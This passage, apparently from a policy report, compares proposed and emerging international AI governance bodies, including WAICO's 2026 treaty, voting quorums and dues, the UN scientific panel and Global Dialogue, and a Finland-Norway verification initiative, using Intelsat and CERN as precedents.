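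As other countries made more international calls, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s and around a fifth by 2001, when Intelsat became a private company. The United States accepted this partly because it kept plenty of influence and its companies still won many of the contracts. But in 1984 President Reagan decided that American satellite systems competing with Intelsat were in the national interest, and the first private competitor launched a satellite four years later.

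Forethought's proposal copies Intelsat's interim stage but could delay the permanent terms until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. That delay could be a serious mistake. Intelsat's smaller members gained influence because their use of the satellites grew and the project needed their business. If AGI made the United States far richer and more powerful, it might need the other members much less by the time talks on the permanent terms began. The smaller founders should insist on fixed dates for reducing the American share, starting before anyone expects AGI, and on a cap like Intelsat's 40 percent cap of 1973.

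### A CERN for AI

CERN takes the opposite approach to voting. Members pay roughly according to national income, but each has one vote in the council, which decides most matters by simple majority. Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Bulgaria. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

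The "Multinational AGI Consortium" that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 borrows CERN's idea of a shared facility but little of its openness. Like Forethought's project, it would have a monopoly on the most advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. It would share the benefits fairly among the states that signed, whereas Forethought's project would pay investors and give outsiders a tenth. Equal benefits make the consortium more attractive to small states but give the United States a worse deal than Forethought's 52 percent. The plan deliberately leaves aside whether governments would accept the moratorium, so it does not explain why the United States, as the leader, would join.

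CERN's large contributors accept having the same vote as small members such as Bulgaria because decisions about which accelerator to build don't threaten their security or their markets. They can also read all the published results, and their companies win some of the contracts. A laboratory that built the world's most powerful AI models would lose these advantages, and its main funders would probably demand weighted votes or vetoes. A laboratory could keep most of the advantages if it studied how to test and control AI systems instead. It could publish much of its work, rent most of its computing power, and give each member one vote without asking the leading country to give up its lead in AI.

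## The AI bodies being set up in 2026

The bodies that governments are setting up require much less of the leading powers than a training limit or a shared laboratory would. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is meant to spread AI technology and align standards. The United Nations has a panel to assess evidence and a forum to discuss it. A group of states led by Finland and Norway wants an institution that would set standards and make verification possible. The table shows how far each had settled the six questions by late 2026.

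| Choice | WAICO | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue | Leaders' call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Secretariat carries out Council decisions | Experts write their own report | Co-chairs summarize the debate | Open |
| Decision rules | Consensus, then two-thirds of those voting | General Assembly appoints the experts | No binding decisions | Open |
| Discretion | Aligns standards; force of decisions unclear | Assesses research, prescribes nothing | None | Open |
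| Financing | Graded dues and outside gifts; size unknown | Existing UN resources | Existing UN resources | Open |
| Staffing | Unclear | 40 experts with UN support | UN staff | Open |
| Siting | Shanghai | No seat of its own | Geneva, then New York | Open; Vienna has offered |

### How WAICO came into being

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Eleven months later, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored the institutional development of fifteen AI bodies and agreements from 0 to 5. They gave one point each for a published founding document, permanent staff, independent funding, a voting method and a settled list of members. WAICO scored one, the UN panel and Dialogue, assessed together, scored three, and the EU's AI Act scored five.

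On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed a founding treaty in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The treaty contains most of what Guey and colleagues had found missing, at least on paper. Five more states signed on 31 July, including Iran and Vietnam. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives a later total of 38.

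The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the 29 original signatories founding members, but a signature usually doesn't bind a state until it ratifies the treaty. China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) prints the one-sentence decision without the treaty's text. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that Russia's government accepted the treaty in November. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the treaty takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

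The WAICO treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force, according to a commentary on its main articles by a professor of international law (Magliveras, 2026). The aviation amendment that took almost ten years needed 128. The low number lets WAICO start quickly, but possibly with very few members.

### Who can decide in WAICO

WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council is a plenary of all members and meets once a year. It can set up smaller bodies, but the founders have not created an executive council to supervise the staff between meetings. The Council elects a chairperson, but the treaty does not define the chairperson's powers.

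A quorum is two-thirds of the members. The Council must first seek consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The table applies these rules to three possible Council sizes, assuming that nobody abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed with a bare quorum | Votes needed with full attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
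| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

With a bare quorum, a decision needs 14 votes among 29 members and two among three. Magliveras gives 13 and one, but 13 is less than two-thirds of 20, and one vote out of two is only half. His worry is still reasonable. If only three states had ratified, two could run the organization. Even with 38 members, 18 could take a decision that the other 20 had not supported.

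By his account, China has no veto and no extra votes. With all 38 members present, it would need 12 allies to block a decision. It could delay a decision for longer while members seek consensus, because someone has to judge when "every effort" has failed, and the treaty seems to leave that judgment to rules of procedure the Council has yet to write.

How much an outvoted state would lose depends on what the Council can decide. Its functions include aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce legally binding principles without a further treaty. This seems doubtful, because he cites no article that obliges members to follow such principles, and a duty to coordinate is a weak basis for inferring a power to bind them. The Council's standards will more likely spread through members buying systems that follow them.

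### Who would pay for WAICO

The Council will set annual contributions using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. The postal union has ten classes, from 1 to 50 units, plus a class of half a unit for the least developed countries, so the largest payer owes at most 100 times as much as the smallest, compared with 22,000 times in the UN's regular budget.

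Magliveras finds the choice of model puzzling. It probably appeals partly because it makes the organization look less Chinese. If the 38 signatories shared the costs in proportion to their UN contributions, China would owe roughly three-quarters of the total. If China instead paid 50 units and the other 37 averaged five each, China's share would be 21 percent.

However, poor members would pay more than under the UN's scale. On a hypothetical budget of $20 million, each of those 235 units would cost about $85,000, so a least developed country would owe about $43,000. The UN's 0.01 percent ceiling for such countries would limit the bill to $2,000. WAICO is supposed to help these countries, so the Council would probably have to use its freedom to adjust the scale.

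WAICO may also accept money from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and no contribution may restrict or distort the organization's purposes. These rules are a useful safeguard, but they don't clearly rule out earmarking. For example, a Chinese cloud company could offer to train officials on its own products, and the gift would fit WAICO's purposes. Members that can't afford to build AI systems would have little reason to vote against it.

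A member can leave with at least a year's notice and still owes any unpaid contributions. This protects the budget in principle, but such debts have been hard to collect after earlier withdrawals from UN agencies.

### The case for WAICO and the case against

China presents WAICO as an answer to unequal access to AI. Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative and saying every nation needs a seat at the table.

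Other members had practical reasons to join. Kazakhstan wanted to gain access to good practice and narrow its technology gap, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. (Kazakhstan invited public comments on the draft until 15 July, the day before the signing.) Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko hoped membership would help promote Russian products abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026).

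Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue that WAICO fills a gap. Western-led bodies tend to admit states that share certain values, and concentrate on rights and safety. UN bodies are open to all states but base their work on human rights. WAICO combines open membership, without a test of values, with a focus on development. The obvious counterexample is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which has nearly universal membership and works on the digital divide. Guey and colleagues reply that the ITU is a technical agency and doesn't make general rules for AI.

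Their measure of orientation adds each body's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scores +2, the UN bodies 0 and the EU's AI Act −2. The subtraction presupposes that development and safety are opposites, so a body that strongly emphasized both would score near 0, as would one that emphasized neither. WAICO's stated purposes include "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI, so it may not fit neatly at one end.

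SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, raises a criticism that is harder to answer. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, it points out that most WAICO members have limited technology of their own and asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. SESEC's list of 37 members includes no EU country. It also omits the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India. China is the only member with developers close to the frontier.

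WAICO is also supposed to match countries that need AI systems with countries that supply them. A body that both writes technical standards and introduces buyers to sellers has a conflict of interest, especially when one member is by far the biggest seller. SESEC is concerned about European competitors, but an Indonesian or Kenyan official has the same reason to worry, because standards that fit one country's products make it expensive to switch to another's.

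This makes staffing the most important choice still open. Magliveras describes no rules for recruiting officials, appointing the head of the Secretariat or amending the treaty. SESEC reported after the signing that WAICO was still settling its leadership. If most of the technical staff came from Chinese ministries and companies, equal votes in an annual meeting would do little to offset their influence. A limit on staff of any one nationality and a separate unit for standards would help considerably.

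Leaving these matters open let the founders go from a proposal to a signed treaty in a year, without arguing over the size of the budget or who got which job. The gaps will not stop WAICO from running courses and projects, because China can pay for those. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years as a Chinese programme, which China could deliver with or without WAICO. The gaps matter much more if WAICO wants states that are not close to China to trust its standards. It would be wrong to fault WAICO for lacking inspectors, because it covers only civilian AI and claims no role in inspecting laboratories or limiting the training of AI models.

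### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution, adopted without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve.

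More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel. The Assembly appointed it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach. Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have stopped the appointments.

The panel's main product is a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which it presents to the Dialogue. The report has to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Governments do not approve it line by line, as they do the summaries of the UN's climate panel. The founders made a good choice for the panel's autonomy, because a government would find it hard to delete an unwelcome finding.

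The conflict rules are weaker, because members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests but may keep them. Disclosure alone lets readers discount a finding but doesn't improve it. Morse, Trager and Lall had suggested going further, with an independent core committee. The panel could still adopt something similar in its own procedures, for instance by keeping members off chapters that deal with a company that funds their research.

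Money is a bigger problem, because the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources when the UN could barely pay its staff. If each member gave 20 working days a year, the panel would have 800 days to review a field that changes every few months, which is less time than four full-time researchers would have. Scientists with other jobs can judge evidence, but somebody else has to collect it, check it and draft the text. Without a paid team, the panel will tend to repeat what larger reports have already found.

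The panel also has no right to see unpublished material. The resolution asks it to synthesize existing research, but much of the best evidence about the newest models is held by the companies that built them, which can choose what to show the panel. Founders could partly fix this without a treaty by getting national AI safety institutes to agree to share test results with the panel in confidence.

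The founders avoided any votes against the resolution by leaving out a budget and a right to information. That was probably worth it for the first year or two, but a panel that spends its first term short of staff may not get a second chance to show governments that it is useful.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in 2027. Like the panel, it does not deal with military uses of AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion.

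A forum like the Dialogue has what it needs to meet, but it can't negotiate much. If each of the UN's 193 members spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take almost ten hours. Magliveras complains that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. This is accurate, but the Dialogue was never given the job of producing binding law. States wanted a meeting that all of them could attend, and one with the power to bind them would have met far more opposition.

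WAICO's founders say they support the Dialogue, and WAICO's functions include promoting convergence with the UN's work. Its signatories make up about a fifth of UN members. If they agree on a position in Shanghai before each Dialogue session, they could have considerable influence over a loosely organized debate, much as regional groups already do at the UN. Other states could object only if they were prepared to coordinate their own positions in the same way.

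In November 2026 a UN General Assembly committee reportedly voted 79 to 57 for a resolution, which suggests that agreement on AI at the UN is getting harder to reach. The figures are unconfirmed, and without the wording of the resolution the vote can't be read as a verdict on any new AI institution. If the figures are right, 58 percent of those voting were in favour, which is enough in a committee that decides by simple majority but would have failed under WAICO's two-thirds rule. Another 57 UN members would have abstained or stayed away. Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations.

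### The call led by Finland and Norway

The appeal launched by Finland and Norway in September 2026 has the most ambitious aim of the four. It calls for an institution that would set standards for frontier models and enable verification. It has no draft treaty and no backing from the United States or China. Leaders of 31 countries attended the follow-up meeting in October, but attending did not commit their countries to join anything. Austria's concept for a centre in Vienna is not due until 2027.

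The absence of the two leading powers matters far more for an inspectorate than for a forum or a training programme. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 percent. An inspectorate that could enter neither country could inspect only roughly a tenth of that total. It could accurately certify that its members were complying with a limit while the largest training runs continued elsewhere.

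The supporters could still do useful work on their own territory. Google, for example, has run a data centre in Hamina, Finland, since 2011, and Finnish law applies there. A group of European governments could require such sites to report large computing jobs and admit inspectors, which would show whether the methods work and what they cost. The US government might well object, and companies could move sensitive work elsewhere. But a year of trial inspections would give negotiators much better evidence than another year of meetings, and it would train people whom a larger agency could later hire.

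Standards and verification also need different timetables. Willing states can agree fairly soon on how to test a model and report an incident, but a right of entry for inspectors will take much longer to negotiate. If supporters insist on creating both together, the negotiations over inspections will delay the standards.

The supporters' most urgent decision is what place the United States and China would have. Silence on this has helped so far, because governments that want to give both powers a veto and governments that would never accept one can support the same appeal. Once drafting begins, they can't both get their way. If the supporters give every state an equal vote, the two powers will probably demand new terms before joining. If they reserve vetoes for two absent states, their own parliaments may ask why. Intelsat's founders dealt with a similar difficulty by agreeing on interim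 terms and a date to renegotiate them. A standards body with equal votes and a fixed review after five years could start without either power, as long as its members accept that they will have to renegotiate the verification terms when the two powers take part.
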